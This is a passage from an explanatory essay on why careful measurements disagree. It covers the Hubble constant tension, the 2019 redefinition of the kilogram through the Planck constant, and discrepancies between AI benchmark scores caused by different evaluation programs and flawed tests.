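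This is a *model-dependent inference*, meaning that the value is calculated from data using a theory, so an error in the theory shifts the value even if the data are perfect. The distance ladder also needs some theory, but much less. For example, it assumes that supernovae do not differ merely because they are further away.

The two values therefore have to agree only if ΛCDM is right. If the model is wrong, the galaxy distances and the microwave data could both be correct, and 67.2 would be the expansion rate of a universe slightly different from ours. Physicists similarly considered whether a term missing from QED could explain the proton radius discrepancy. They could test QED in the laboratory, but they can't rerun the early universe to test ΛCDM.

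The microwave data are probably not at fault, because the Planck satellite and two ground-based telescopes, in Chile and at the South Pole, give consistent results. The same sound waves also left a preferred spacing between galaxies, which the DESI survey has measured. Combining that spacing with the amount of ordinary matter inferred from the light elements made in the Big Bang gives 68.51 ± 0.58 without any microwave data. But both low values depend on a sound horizon calculated from the standard theory, so an error in that calculation would make both wrong.

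It is easy to estimate how wrong the sound horizon would have to be. Suppose that matter makes up the same share of the universe's energy today as in ΛCDM. All distances since recombination then vary as $1/H_0$, so the observed angle fixes the product $r_s H_0$. To raise $H_0$ to the ladder's value,

$$\frac{r_s^{\text{new}}}{r_s^{\text{old}}} = \frac{67.2}{73.5} = 0.914.$$

The sound horizon would have to shrink by about 9%, from 145 to 133 megaparsecs.

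### Testing the ladder by removing its parts

About 40 specialists met in Bern in March 2025 to combine the ladder's many versions into one result. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Local Distance Network* how they chose the methods by anonymous vote before anyone had calculated $H_0$, and treated the votes as binding. Cepheids got 28 of 29 votes for the main analysis, while Type II supernovae got 15 of 32, just short of the required majority. The result was 73.50 ± 0.81. The journal version, published in April 2026, gives the same value.

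The group paid close attention to shared errors. Every distance based on NGC 4258 inherits the uncertainty of that galaxy's own distance, about 0.032 magnitudes. As with the laboratories' shared reference bar, averaging does not reduce this part. If astronomers measure 20 galaxies this way, each with a private error of 0.05 magnitudes, the uncertainty of the mean is

$$\sqrt{0.032^2 + \frac{0.05^2}{20}} = 0.034,$$

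or 1.6% in distance. Treating the 20 results as independent would give only 0.6%. Casertano and colleagues wrote all their measurements as one system of linear equations and found the solution that minimises

$$\chi^2 = (y - Ax)^{T} C^{-1} (y - Ax).$$

The list $y$ holds the measurements, $x$ holds the unknown distances, calibrations and $\log H_0$, and the matrix $A$ records which unknowns affect each measurement. The covariance matrix $C$ has each measurement's variance on its diagonal and the covariances from shared errors elsewhere. The best fit has a $\chi^2$ of 117.6 with 119 degrees of freedom, so the measurements scatter about as much as expected from their stated uncertainties, unlike the measurements of $G$.

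The group then removed one ingredient at a time. The last column below compares each result with the microwave value that they used, 67.24 ± 0.35. (Li and colleagues quote a slightly updated value, 67.19 ± 0.38.)

| Removed | $H_0$ | Sigma above microwave value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.50 ± 0.81 | 7.1 |
| Cepheids | 72.51 ± 1.30 | 3.9 |
| Red giants | 73.53 ± 0.88 | 6.7 |
| Milky Way parallaxes | 73.61 ± 0.93 | 6.4 |
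| Large Magellanic Cloud as anchor | 73.34 ± 0.85 | 6.6 |
| NGC 4258 as anchor | 73.08 ± 0.92 | 5.9 |
| Type Ia supernovae | 73.43 ± 1.80 | 3.4 |
| All Hubble Space Telescope data | 73.75 ± 1.33 | 4.8 |
| All James Webb Space Telescope data | 73.00 ± 0.86 | 6.2 |

Removing any one of these methods changes the value by no more than 1, so an error in one of them could not explain a gap of 6. The very high significance is less secure, because removing either Cepheids or Type Ia supernovae lowers it to below 4 sigma.

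Removing one ingredient from an analysis often removes others. Without Cepheids, the analysis also loses 20 of its 55 nearby supernovae, because nobody has measured their distances any other way. When Casertano and colleagues dropped those supernovae but kept the Cepheids, they got a Hubble constant of 72.87. Most of the fall from 73.50 to 72.51 when Cepheids are removed therefore comes from changing the supernova sample.

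Any two runs in these tests share most of their data, so they would give similar values even if those data contained an error. A stronger test splits the network into two paths with nothing in common. One path starts from the Milky Way and the Magellanic Clouds, uses Cepheids, Type Ia supernovae and, to a lesser extent, elliptical galaxies, and gives 73.11 ± 0.92. The other starts from NGC 4258 and uses red giants, the graininess of images of distant galaxies (which look smoother the farther away they are) and water clouds orbiting distant black holes. It gives 73.45 ± 1.78. If the true value is 67.2, both results must be too high by about the same amount for unrelated reasons.

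### The lower value from Freedman's group

Wendy Freedman, who led an earlier Hubble Space Telescope project on $H_0$, is not an author of the network paper, although the network includes her group's data. Freedman, Madore and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP)*, use red giants to calibrate 24 nearby supernovae and find an $H_0$ of 70.39. Their statistical uncertainty is 1.22, their systematic uncertainty is 1.33, and they allow another 0.70 for the supernovae. These combine to 1.94, or about 3%. The result is compatible with both other values, since it is 1.6 sigma above the microwave value and, if we ignore the data it shares with the network, 1.5 sigma below the network's.

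The choice of star explains little of the difference. In 17 galaxies measured both ways, red giants and Cepheids give distances that differ by only 1.2% on average, while the two values of $H_0$ differ by more than 4%. Most of the difference must come from the supernovae.

Casertano and colleagues traced it by repeating Freedman's analysis within their network:

| Supernovae used | $H_0$ |
|---|---|
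| Freedman's 24, original analysis of their light | 70.31 |
| The same 24, newer software and data | 72.05 |
| All 35 with red-giant distances, newer software and data | 72.66 |

The older software over-corrected for supernovae that fade unusually slowly. These make up about 8% of the distant sample but are rare in the nearby one, so the error did not cancel. The software's developer had revised it to fix this, so there is support for the correction besides the better agreement it brings. But the group looked for faults in the older supernova data behind a result that disagreed with its own, and Birge worried about this kind of selective search. The changes to individual supernovae went in both directions, which is reassuring.

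Freedman's group argues that its 24 supernovae have a similar range of brightness to the distant ones, and reports that leaving out individual supernovae or changing the redshift limit gives values between 69.8 and 70.7, all below 73. The software cannot be the whole explanation either, because Casertano and colleagues got only 71.09 when they used the same 24 supernovae with a different compilation of supernova data.

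Freedman and colleagues also doubt that anyone has reached 1% precision. When the main Cepheid team reanalysed its own images, some distances changed by up to 0.3 magnitudes, and the average change was enough to lower $H_0$ by 1.6%. Twelve of that team's 42 supernovae carry half the weight. Neighbouring stars may also blend with distant Cepheids and make them look too bright. Blending seems unlikely to explain the whole tension, because the Webb telescope, which separates stars much better, gives a slightly higher $H_0$ than the Hubble telescope does. But Webb has not yet observed most of the farthest Cepheid galaxies.

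Finding the tip of the red giant branch also takes judgement. Li and colleagues report that measurements of the tip in eleven fields around NGC 4258 can differ by 0.3 magnitudes. In their public exercise, 22 participants submitted 26 analyses of the same archive of star catalogues, choosing which galaxies and settings to use. Their values of $H_0$ had a standard deviation of 7.38, about 3.4 times the typical stated uncertainty. This scatter shows how much an inexperienced analyst can change the answer with choices that the stated uncertainty leaves out. It doesn't measure the error in published work, because many participants were trainees and nobody was blinded.

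### Two earlier disputes

Edwin Hubble's 1929 value for $H_0$ was about 500 km/s/Mpc, which implied that the universe was roughly 2 billion years old, younger than the oldest rocks on Earth. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that astronomers had treated two kinds of Cepheid as one. The young kind, which Hubble had observed in the Andromeda galaxy, is about 1.5 magnitudes brighter than the old kind with the same period, but astronomers had been using a brightness scale that fitted the old kind. Since $10^{1.5/5} = 2.0$, the estimated distances to other galaxies doubled and $H_0$ fell by half. Baade had become suspicious when the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain failed to show another type of variable star that should have been visible in Andromeda at the accepted distance.

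In the 1970s and 1980s, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann found values near 50 while Gérard de Vaucouleurs found values near 100, and each side stated uncertainties of around 10%. Freedman and colleagues attribute the long-standing factor-of-two uncertainty to dust, badly calibrated brightnesses, differences in the stars' chemical composition and blended images. Better detectors and the Hubble Space Telescope led to a value of 72 in 2001, with a statistical uncertainty of 3 and a systematic uncertainty of 7, so both sides had been wrong.

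This history supports Freedman's caution, and so does the fact that 5-sigma disagreements in physics often turn out to come from hidden errors. But both camps in that dispute used the distance ladder, often on the same galaxies. Today's ladder has two paths with separate anchors and separate stars, and their results agree.

### Routes that avoid the ladder

When a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar (a very bright galactic centre), its gravity bends the quasar's light and we see several images. The light takes longer on some routes than others, so a flicker appears in one image days or weeks before another. For a given distribution of mass in the lens, the delay is inversely proportional to $H_0$. The TDCOSMO collaboration measured 11 such quasars in a blind analysis. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) reports an $H_0$ of 71.1, with an uncertainty of about 2.4.

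The main difficulty is that an even sheet of extra mass can leave the images unchanged while altering the delays. The team limits this error by measuring how fast stars move inside the lens galaxy, which shows how much mass is there. The result is 1.7 sigma above the microwave value and 0.9 sigma below the network's. According to the collaboration's companion paper, *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), the result is not precise enough to test the tension independently.

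Astronomers have also timed supernovae behind lenses. For one of these supernovae, Freedman and colleagues cite three values of the Hubble constant between 64.8 and 66.6, with uncertainties of about 3.5 to 4.4. These values are closer to 67 than to 73, but according to *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses* (2026), the lensed supernovae and quasars agree statistically, and many of their systematic errors differ. In *A definitive test of the Hubble tension*, Treu, Shajib and colleagues (2026) propose to reach 1.5% precision with Webb observations of 18 lensed quasars. The programme has been approved and would separate 67 from 73 at about 5 sigma.

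Gravitational waves offer another way to measure the Hubble constant. When two neutron stars merge, the shape of the signal shows how strong the waves were at the source, and comparing this with their strength on Earth gives the distance. A telescope can identify the host galaxy and measure its redshift. Astronomers have done this well for only one merger, seen in 2017, and the first estimate was 70 with an uncertainty of about 10. The largest problem was that a distant merger seen face-on looks much like a nearer one seen at an angle. *Astronomers Use a Neutron Star Merger to Measure Cosmic Expansion* (Williams, 2026) describes a new attempt by Swinburne University of Technology and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to combine the gravitational waves with telescope observations. A single merger cannot settle the dispute, but more would be very useful because this method shares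 almost nothing with the ladder.

### Changing the theory

Most proposals try to shrink the sound horizon. One way is to make the early universe expand faster, which leaves the sound waves less time to travel. The square of the expansion rate is proportional to the energy density, so shrinking the horizon by 9% would take about 20% more energy density if the extra energy were always present before recombination. *Early dark energy* is a proposed ingredient that adds energy briefly before recombination and then fades.

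The obstacle is that a higher $H_0$ can imply denser matter, which clumps together more. If matter keeps the same share of today's total energy, its density rises with the square of $H_0$, again by about 20%. Li and colleagues note that early dark energy tends to predict more clustering, which may worsen a separate disagreement with galaxy surveys.

Other theorists propose that recombination happened earlier, for instance because fundamental constants had slightly different values then. The sound waves would then have stopped sooner. But the timing of recombination also affects the finest details of the microwave background, which ground-based telescopes now measure well. *What it takes to solve the Hubble tension* (2026) considers such changes in light of recent data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and DESI.

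If only the sound horizon were wrong, estimates that do not use it should be near 73.5. Freedman and colleagues quote three such estimates from DESI data combined with other observations, 66.7, 67.9 and 67.8, each with an uncertainty of about 2. They lie roughly 2.6 to 3.6 sigma below the network's value. This is evidence against the simplest versions of the idea, but it is not decisive, because the estimates still use ΛCDM in other ways and extra early energy could bias them too.

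A change after recombination would alter the later expansion without affecting the sound horizon, perhaps through varying dark energy. When Wong combines the lenses with DESI and supernova data, constant dark energy is disfavoured at 2.3 to 2.5 sigma, which is weak evidence that it varies. But galaxy spacings and supernovae trace the expansion over the past several billion years, and they make a change large enough to raise $H_0$ to 73.5 unlikely.

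Finally, both values could be right if we lived in an unusually empty region, where space expands faster than average. The ladder would then measure the local rate and the microwave background the global one. The region would need to extend roughly several hundred megaparsecs from us and have roughly half the average density of matter. If it ended within the range of distances covered by the supernovae, nearer supernovae should give a different rate from farther ones. Changing the range of distances used moved the network's value by at most about 0.8.

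Freedman's group still finds a value compatible with ΛCDM, and no proposed change to the theory has won general acceptance. Li and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they describe a growing consensus that the theory needs some change in both the early and the late universe. In December 2026 Aarhus Cosmology, a group in Denmark, began testing 24 candidate changes on the same data, one a day. In *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026), the group ranks them by how much they improve the fit after a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. It cautions that many of the models are "phenomenological toys" and that the ranking depends on which parameter values one considers plausible beforehand.

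## Agreement required in advance: the redefinition of the kilogram

Metrologists wanted to use the Planck constant to redefine the kilogram, so they set something close to a deadline for its measured values to agree, which nobody can do for the Hubble constant.

From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype, kept at the BIPM near Paris. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) gives the common estimate that the cylinder's mass changed by at least 50 micrograms (µg) in its first century. The plan was to replace the cylinder by giving an exact value to the Planck constant $h$, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The unit of $h$, kg m<sup>2</sup> s<sup>−1</sup>, contains the kilogram, and the metre and the second already had definitions, so fixing $h$ would define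 the kilogram.

The new kilogram had to match the old one, so laboratories first had to measure $h$ using masses calibrated against the prototype. An error of one part per billion (ppb) in $h$ would change the kilogram by one microgram. Two very different methods could measure $h$ with an uncertainty of about 20 ppb.

### Weighing with electrical power

Bryan Kibble of Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) proposed one of them in 1975. In a *Kibble balance*, formerly called a watt balance, a coil with a wire of length $L$ hangs in a magnetic field $B$. The experimenter adjusts the current $I$ until the magnetic force holds up a mass $m$:

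$$BLI = mg.$$

The product $BL$ is very hard to measure directly. Older balances relied on calculating this kind of factor from the shape of the coils, which limited them to about one part in 100,000. Kibble's idea was to remove the mass, move the same coil through the same field at a speed $v$, and measure the voltage $U$ that this produces:

$$BLv = U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad mgv = UI.$$

$BL$ has dropped out, leaving mechanical power on one side and electrical power on the other. Two quantum effects then bring in $h$. A superconducting junction exposed to microwaves of frequency $f_1$ produces a voltage of $f_1h/2e$, where $e$ is the electron's charge. The current follows from a similar voltage, $f_2h/2e$, across a resistor calibrated against the quantum Hall effect, which gives a resistance of $h/ne^2$ for a whole number $n$. The charge cancels in the product $UI$, and

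$$h = \frac{4mgv}{f_1 f_2 n}.$$

Gravity has to be known to a few ppb at the exact position of the mass. Leaman, Haddad and colleagues (2014) mapped it for a new balance at NIST in *A determination of the local acceleration of gravity*. In one corner of the laboratory, gravity fell by about 2.5 ppb for each centimetre of height. They also had to allow for the gravitational pull of the balance's 816-kilogram magnet.

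### Counting atoms in a sphere

The other method starts from a nearly perfect one-kilogram sphere of crystalline silicon, about 94 millimetres across. The atoms sit in a regular lattice of cubes with side $a$, eight atoms to a cube, so a sphere of volume $V$ contains $8V/a^3$ of them, or about $2.15 \times 10^{25}$. Physicists measure $a$ with X-rays and $V$ with laser light. Dividing the sphere's mass by the number of atoms gives the mass of one silicon atom, and atomic physics links that mass to $h$:

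$$h = \frac{m\,a^3}{8V} \cdot \frac{A_r(\text{e})}{A_r(\text{Si})} \cdot \frac{c\,\alpha^2}{2R_\infty}$$

$A_r(\text{e})$ and $A_r(\text{Si})$ are the relative masses of the electron and the silicon atom, $\alpha$ is about 1/137, and $R_\infty$ is the Rydberg constant. The atomic constants add less than 1 ppb of uncertainty. The sphere is harder to measure accurately. An error of 0.3 nanometres in its diameter, roughly the width of an atom, changes $h$ by 10 ppb. The team must also subtract the mass of the thin oxide layer on the surface.

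The two methods have hardly any sources of error in common except the calibration of their masses against the prototype.

### The conditions of 2013

The Consultative Committee for Mass, which advises the BIPM's governing body, decided beforehand how good the evidence had to be. BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM (2013)* (2013) lists four conditions:

1. At least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, yield "consistent values" of $h$ with standard uncertainties of at most 50 ppb.
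2. At least one of these results has an uncertainty of at most 20 ppb.
3. Laboratories have compared the BIPM's reference masses, and those used in the experiments, as directly as possible with the prototype.
4. Laboratories have validated the procedures for realising the new kilogram and passing it on to users.

The recommendation doesn't define "consistent". Richard and Ullrich's *CCM and CCU roadmap for the revised SI* shows the publication of consistent results by both methods as a scheduled step, like the meetings and the drafting of documents. The closing date for new data was 1 July 2017.

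### How the earlier disagreements ended

In the early 2000s, the silicon method gave a value of $h$ about 1,000 ppb higher than the Kibble balances. The spheres were made of natural silicon at the time, a mixture of three isotopes, and the calculation needs their average mass. Silicon-30 makes up about 3.1% of the mixture, and misjudging that share by 0.0014 percentage points would shift $h$ by 1,000 ppb. Such an error was probably the cause. An international team, the Avogadro project, then had spheres made from silicon that was more than 99.99% silicon-28, so the other isotopes hardly mattered, and the large discrepancy disappeared.

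The Kibble balances also disagreed with each other. The table compares their published values with the one eventually adopted, $6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds:

| Result | Difference (ppb) | Standard uncertainty (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2007 | −187 | 36 |
| NPL, as first published | +121 | 66 |
| NPL, after adjustment | +163 | 200 |
| NRC (Canada), first value | +72 | 65 |
| NRC, 2014 | +29 | 19 |
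| NIST, 2014 | −54 | 45 |
| NIST, 2015 summary | −119 | 57 |

The British and Canadian results come from the same balance. NPL found a possible error in the way the balance loaded and unloaded the mass, tripled the uncertainty of its result, and sold the balance to Canada's National Research Council (NRC) in 2009. NRC then investigated how the load stretched the coil's supports and tilted the base. Its 2014 value was still 216 ppb above NIST's 2007 value, a disagreement of 5.3 sigma.

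The American balance also had problems. In the spring of 2010 its results suddenly rose by 70 to 90 ppb and their daily scatter doubled. *Determination of the Planck constant using a watt balance* (Schlamminger, Haddad and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team had modified the electrical system just before the rise. The team then replaced a voltage chip, the knife edge on which the balance turns, and some brass parts that had become magnetised, but the results stayed high. It also tested the most obvious difference from the Canadian balance, which used permanent magnets instead of NIST's superconducting coils. Changing the strength of the field shifted $h$ by 7 ± 25 ppb, which gave no clear sign that the magnet was at fault.

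NIST then measured $h$ again without knowing the exact mass on the balance. Its mass group added a secret offset of up to 500 ppb to every calibration, much as Schlamminger's team later did for $G$, and revealed the offset during a public talk in June 2013. The new value was much closer to the Canadian one, but the cause of the 2010 jump was never established. At a meeting in 2017, a NIST representative said only that the fault was presumably in the electronics.

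In 2014 the BIPM made the comparison with the prototype that the third condition required, and found that the mass unit it had been passing on to laboratories was 35 µg too large. Schlamminger, Steiner and colleagues (2015), in *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance*, therefore lowered NIST's latest value by 35 ppb. They averaged the corrected value with the older data and added 35 ppb of uncertainty, half the size of the unexplained jump. The Canadian values in the table predate the BIPM's discovery.

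NIST's replacement balance had a permanent magnet. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (Haddad, Seifert and colleagues, 2017) reports a value from this balance that is 33 ppb below the adopted one, with an uncertainty of 13 ppb. The old conflict had largely disappeared, although nobody had explained it.

### The 2017 data and the missing word

By the closing date there were eight results for $h$, and they did not agree. The best Canadian result was 3 ± 9 ppb below the adopted value, the new American result was 33 ± 13 ppb below it, and the newest silicon result was 38 ± 12 ppb above it. The American and silicon results differed by 71 ppb, or 4 sigma.

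Results disagreed within each method, so the two methods were probably not measuring different quantities. If the quantum effects behind the Kibble balance departed slightly from theory, all the balances should have differed from all the spheres by the same amount. In BIPM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017), the minutes of the mass committee's meeting that May, a member from Italy's metrology institute points out that two balances built on the same principle gave different results, and that the Avogadro project got different results from different crystals.

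Lars Nielsen of Denmark's metrology institute reviewed the conditions for the committee. A chi-squared test gave a 2.2% probability of so much scatter by chance among the results then available, and 0.15% for the three independent experiments alone. Leaving out the newest silicon result would have made the rest consistent, but the German and Japanese institutes trusted that result more than the older silicon ones. The committee could also have followed CODATA's usual practice and enlarged the uncertainties. For the three independent experiments this took a factor of 2.55, which raised the best uncertainty from 9 to 23 ppb, so satisfying the first condition this way would have broken the second.

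Nielsen concluded that the first two conditions were not strictly met without an adjustment, but that the conditions had been met "in spirit". Germany's institute, PTB, disagreed. Its representative, Frank Härtig, proposed a four-year delay, arguing that CODATA's recommended values of $h$ had moved by the equivalent of 200 µg since 1998 and might keep moving. Antonio Possolo of NIST replied that a consensus value recalculated after each new result since 1979 would have oscillated without drifting significantly.

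The committee went ahead. BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM (2017)* states that the 2013 conditions "are met". It repeats those conditions but drops the word "consistent" from the requirement that experiments yield "consistent values". The next paragraph acknowledges that the most recent precise results fail the chi-squared test.

The committee had good practical reasons to proceed. The adopted value of $h$ had an uncertainty of about 10 ppb, which was low enough for nearly every user, and the old system had just turned out to be wrong by 35 µg without anyone noticing. But the committee would have been more accurate to say that it was waiving the consistency condition.

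### A consensus value for the kilogram

The new definition took effect on 20 May 2019. Mohr and colleagues point out that CODATA no longer needs to consider the many measurements that used to determine $h$. But the disagreement remained. The same experiments now measure mass, and one that used to give too high a value of $h$ now gives too low a mass.

In principle, any national institute with a working experiment can now produce its own kilogram. In 2017 these kilograms would have differed by about 70 µg, close to the 83 µg limit given in the committee's minutes for calibrating the best class of commercial weights. The committee therefore asked institutes to use a shared *consensus value* until their results agree within their uncertainties. Stock, Davidson and Fang give worldwide uniformity as the reason in *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*. Until the consensus value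 took effect in February 2021, the BIPM continued to assign the prototype a mass of exactly one kilogram, but now with an uncertainty of 10 µg.

The consensus value comes from *key comparisons*, formal tests of how well national laboratories agree. Each institute uses its Kibble balance or silicon sphere to determine the mass of one or two of its one-kilogram standards, then sends them to the BIPM, which weighs them all against each other. The table shows four institutes' results in micrograms, relative to the mass unit that the BIPM maintains from the old prototype. The years are those in the comparisons' official names.

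| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Canada (Kibble balance) | −3.4 ± 11.8 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | +9.5 ± 11.8 |
| NIST, USA (Kibble balance) | −18.5 ± 27.0 | −15.8 ± 26.6 | −15.0 ± 13.5 |
| NMIJ, Japan (silicon) | −16.6 ± 21.4 | −8.6 ± 23.4 | −21.5 ± 21.0 |
| PTB, Germany (silicon) | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |
| Reference value (weighted mean) | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |
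| Gap between Canada and Germany | 2.1 sigma | 2.8 sigma | 1.5 sigma |

PTB's deficit of 40 µg (40 ppb) in the first comparison is close in size to the 38 ppb excess in the silicon value of 2017. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that PTB has since found part of the cause. Its software for analysing X-ray spectra had overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen in the spheres' surface layer. Correcting this added about 15 µg to PTB's masses, roughly half of the change between its last two results. PTB found the fault while working on measurements it made in 2024, so the four-year delay it had asked for might well have been too short to help.

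Ten institutes took part in the third comparison, which ran from September 2024 to December 2025. The results passed the chi-squared test, with a value of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. Passing is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because several of the ten have large uncertainties and the silicon results are not independent. Taiwan's institute measured only the surface of its sphere and took the other properties from PTB, while the Japanese and German institutes both use spheres from the Avogadro project. The BIPM and the Chinese institute also agreed to withdraw one of two Chinese standards from the comparison after seeing its result, which differed from the other's by 195 µg. Nobody found the reason for the difference.

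Stock and Davidson (2026) average the three reference values to −14.9 µg in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, and the committee's rules allow it to limit any change to 5 µg to spare users sudden jumps. The third consensus value is therefore −12 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The calculation is dated 7 January 2026, and the value took effect on 1 March 2026, according to BIPM's *Mise en œuvre de la troisième valeur de consensus du kilogramme*. A mass calibrated under the old definition now counts as 12 µg lighter.

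### Whether a deadline produces agreement

Most of the laboratories that had to agree wanted the redefinition, and their representatives sat on the committee that judged the result. The deadline also limited how long anyone would keep looking for errors. Both pressures could cause results to cluster around accepted values, as they have in other fields.

The committee heard a version of this criticism in 2017. In a trial comparison of masses the year before, four of five institutes had agreed within one standard uncertainty. Andrea Peruzzi of the Dutch institute asked how such good agreement was possible when the values of $h$ were discordant. Nielsen answered that the participants in effect already knew what the results would be. Alan Steele of NRC disagreed and described how rigorously his laboratory had produced its data. His account may well be true, but knowing the expected answer can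 bias even careful work.

NIST's hidden offset was a safeguard, and Schlamminger and colleagues argue that the BIPM's 35 µg error acted as a second one, since nobody knew about it during the measurements. But neither safeguard applied to the decision about how to combine ten years of data. The team took a plain average of three periods, whose values were 29, 95 and 106 ppb above an older reference value of $h$, and got 77 ppb. Weighting the periods by their statistical scatter would have given about 53 ppb, further from the Canadian result. The team had sensible reasons for trusting the later data more, including the blinding, but it chose the plain average after seeing all the values.

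The best evidence against forced convergence is that the 2017 results failed the test. Laboratories adjusting their values to meet the deadline would be unlikely to end up 4 sigma apart. The pressure seems to have affected how the committee interpreted its own condition more than it affected the measurements. The later comparisons don't show suspiciously close agreement either. With ten results, chance alone would give a chi-squared of 5.5 or less about one time in five. The published figures for the first two comparisons give 5.2 and 8.9, where about 6 and 8 would be normal.

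The consensus value also reduces the pressure, because an institute with an outlying result can still issue calibrations that match everyone else's. But the arrangement ends only when the laboratories agree. Among other criteria, at least five experiments must give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons. Any institute with standards calibrated at the BIPM can work out roughly where its new result will fall before submitting it. A hidden offset like NIST's would prevent that, and NIST needed only its own mass group's cooperation to arrange one.

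## When AI capability estimates differ because a method is at fault

Unlike laboratories that compare kilograms, AI evaluators can exchange exact copies of their test programs and of a model's answers, so two groups with different scores can check each other's work line by line. They sometimes find the cause of a disagreement within weeks, whereas physicists still don't know why the older proton radii were too large.

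### One test, three programs

In 2023 users of a public ranking of language models noticed that LLaMA, a model from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company, which hosts the ranking, ran three programs for this test on the same models. The scores are in per cent, and guessing would give 25:

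| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Sampling 14,000 questions gives a standard uncertainty of only about 0.4 percentage points, and all three programs used the same questions. But they scored the answers differently. The original program compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D and took the highest. HELM, from Stanford, required the model to produce the right letter itself. The Harness, which the ranking used, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter together with its text. It also worded the prompt slightly differently. Hugging Face did not change these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed to the difference in scores.

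Another reason to blame the Harness, besides the disagreement, is that it compared the probabilities of whole answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so long answers tend to come out less probable than short ones, regardless of the model's knowledge. The Harness's developers later changed it to work like the original program. Applying the same correction to every model would not have fixed the old scores, because the Harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by 7. It also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B. However, the agreement between the other two programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because both score the letter of the answer.

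Other inconsistencies in MMLU scores persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that used standard prompts, and published every prompt and prediction so that outsiders could trace differences between scores to their source.

### Government institutes run the same tests

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8 ± 0.6% in Britain's and 96.4 ± 0.5% in the United States'. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that their programs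 differed in how they extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The stated uncertainties match what sampling GSM8K's 1,319 questions alone would produce, so they could not have revealed a faulty program. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. That would be 2 sigma if the results were independent, but both runs used the same questions and model. The British run missed about 69 questions and the American run about 47. If, say, both missed the same 35, then the British run alone missed 34 and the American run alone missed 12, a disagreement of about 3 sigma. The British institute used different worked examples in its prompt, which may explain the difference.

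On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and measured a score of 73.3 ± 0.4. The Singaporean institute added four examples and measured 77.5. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent more time improving the prompt, and measured 82.7 ± 0.3. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. In the analysis of the gravitational constant, this excess spread would count as dark uncertainty, but here the institutes knew its source.

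The network's second exercise covered several languages. The automated scores looked fairly similar across them, but according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, people fluent in those languages found errors in the automated grading.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report how two unnamed models performed on hacking tasks when evaluators varied the settings. On the 79 tasks of the Intercode benchmark, Model E solved 67.5% with the standard prompt, 62.0% with a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning and 62.8% with one that added a worked example.

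Some of the expected causes made little difference. Doubling Model E's limit on the harder Cybench benchmark from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) barely changed its score, even though it had reached the limit in about 81% of its failures. A statistical analysis of all the settings found that most had little effect and that the choice of benchmark mattered most. An automated scan flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard Intercode tasks. If those tasks needed the internet, some of the failures were the evaluators' fault rather than the model's.

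### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A program that grades computer code can reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software, and a solution counts only if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs and the description only one. (Maintainers may also reject code that passes good tests, but that is a different standard of success and not a fault in the tests.)

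If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%. But OpenAI audited only tasks that its own model often failed, so it was likely to find errors that lower scores and to miss tests that accept wrong solutions.

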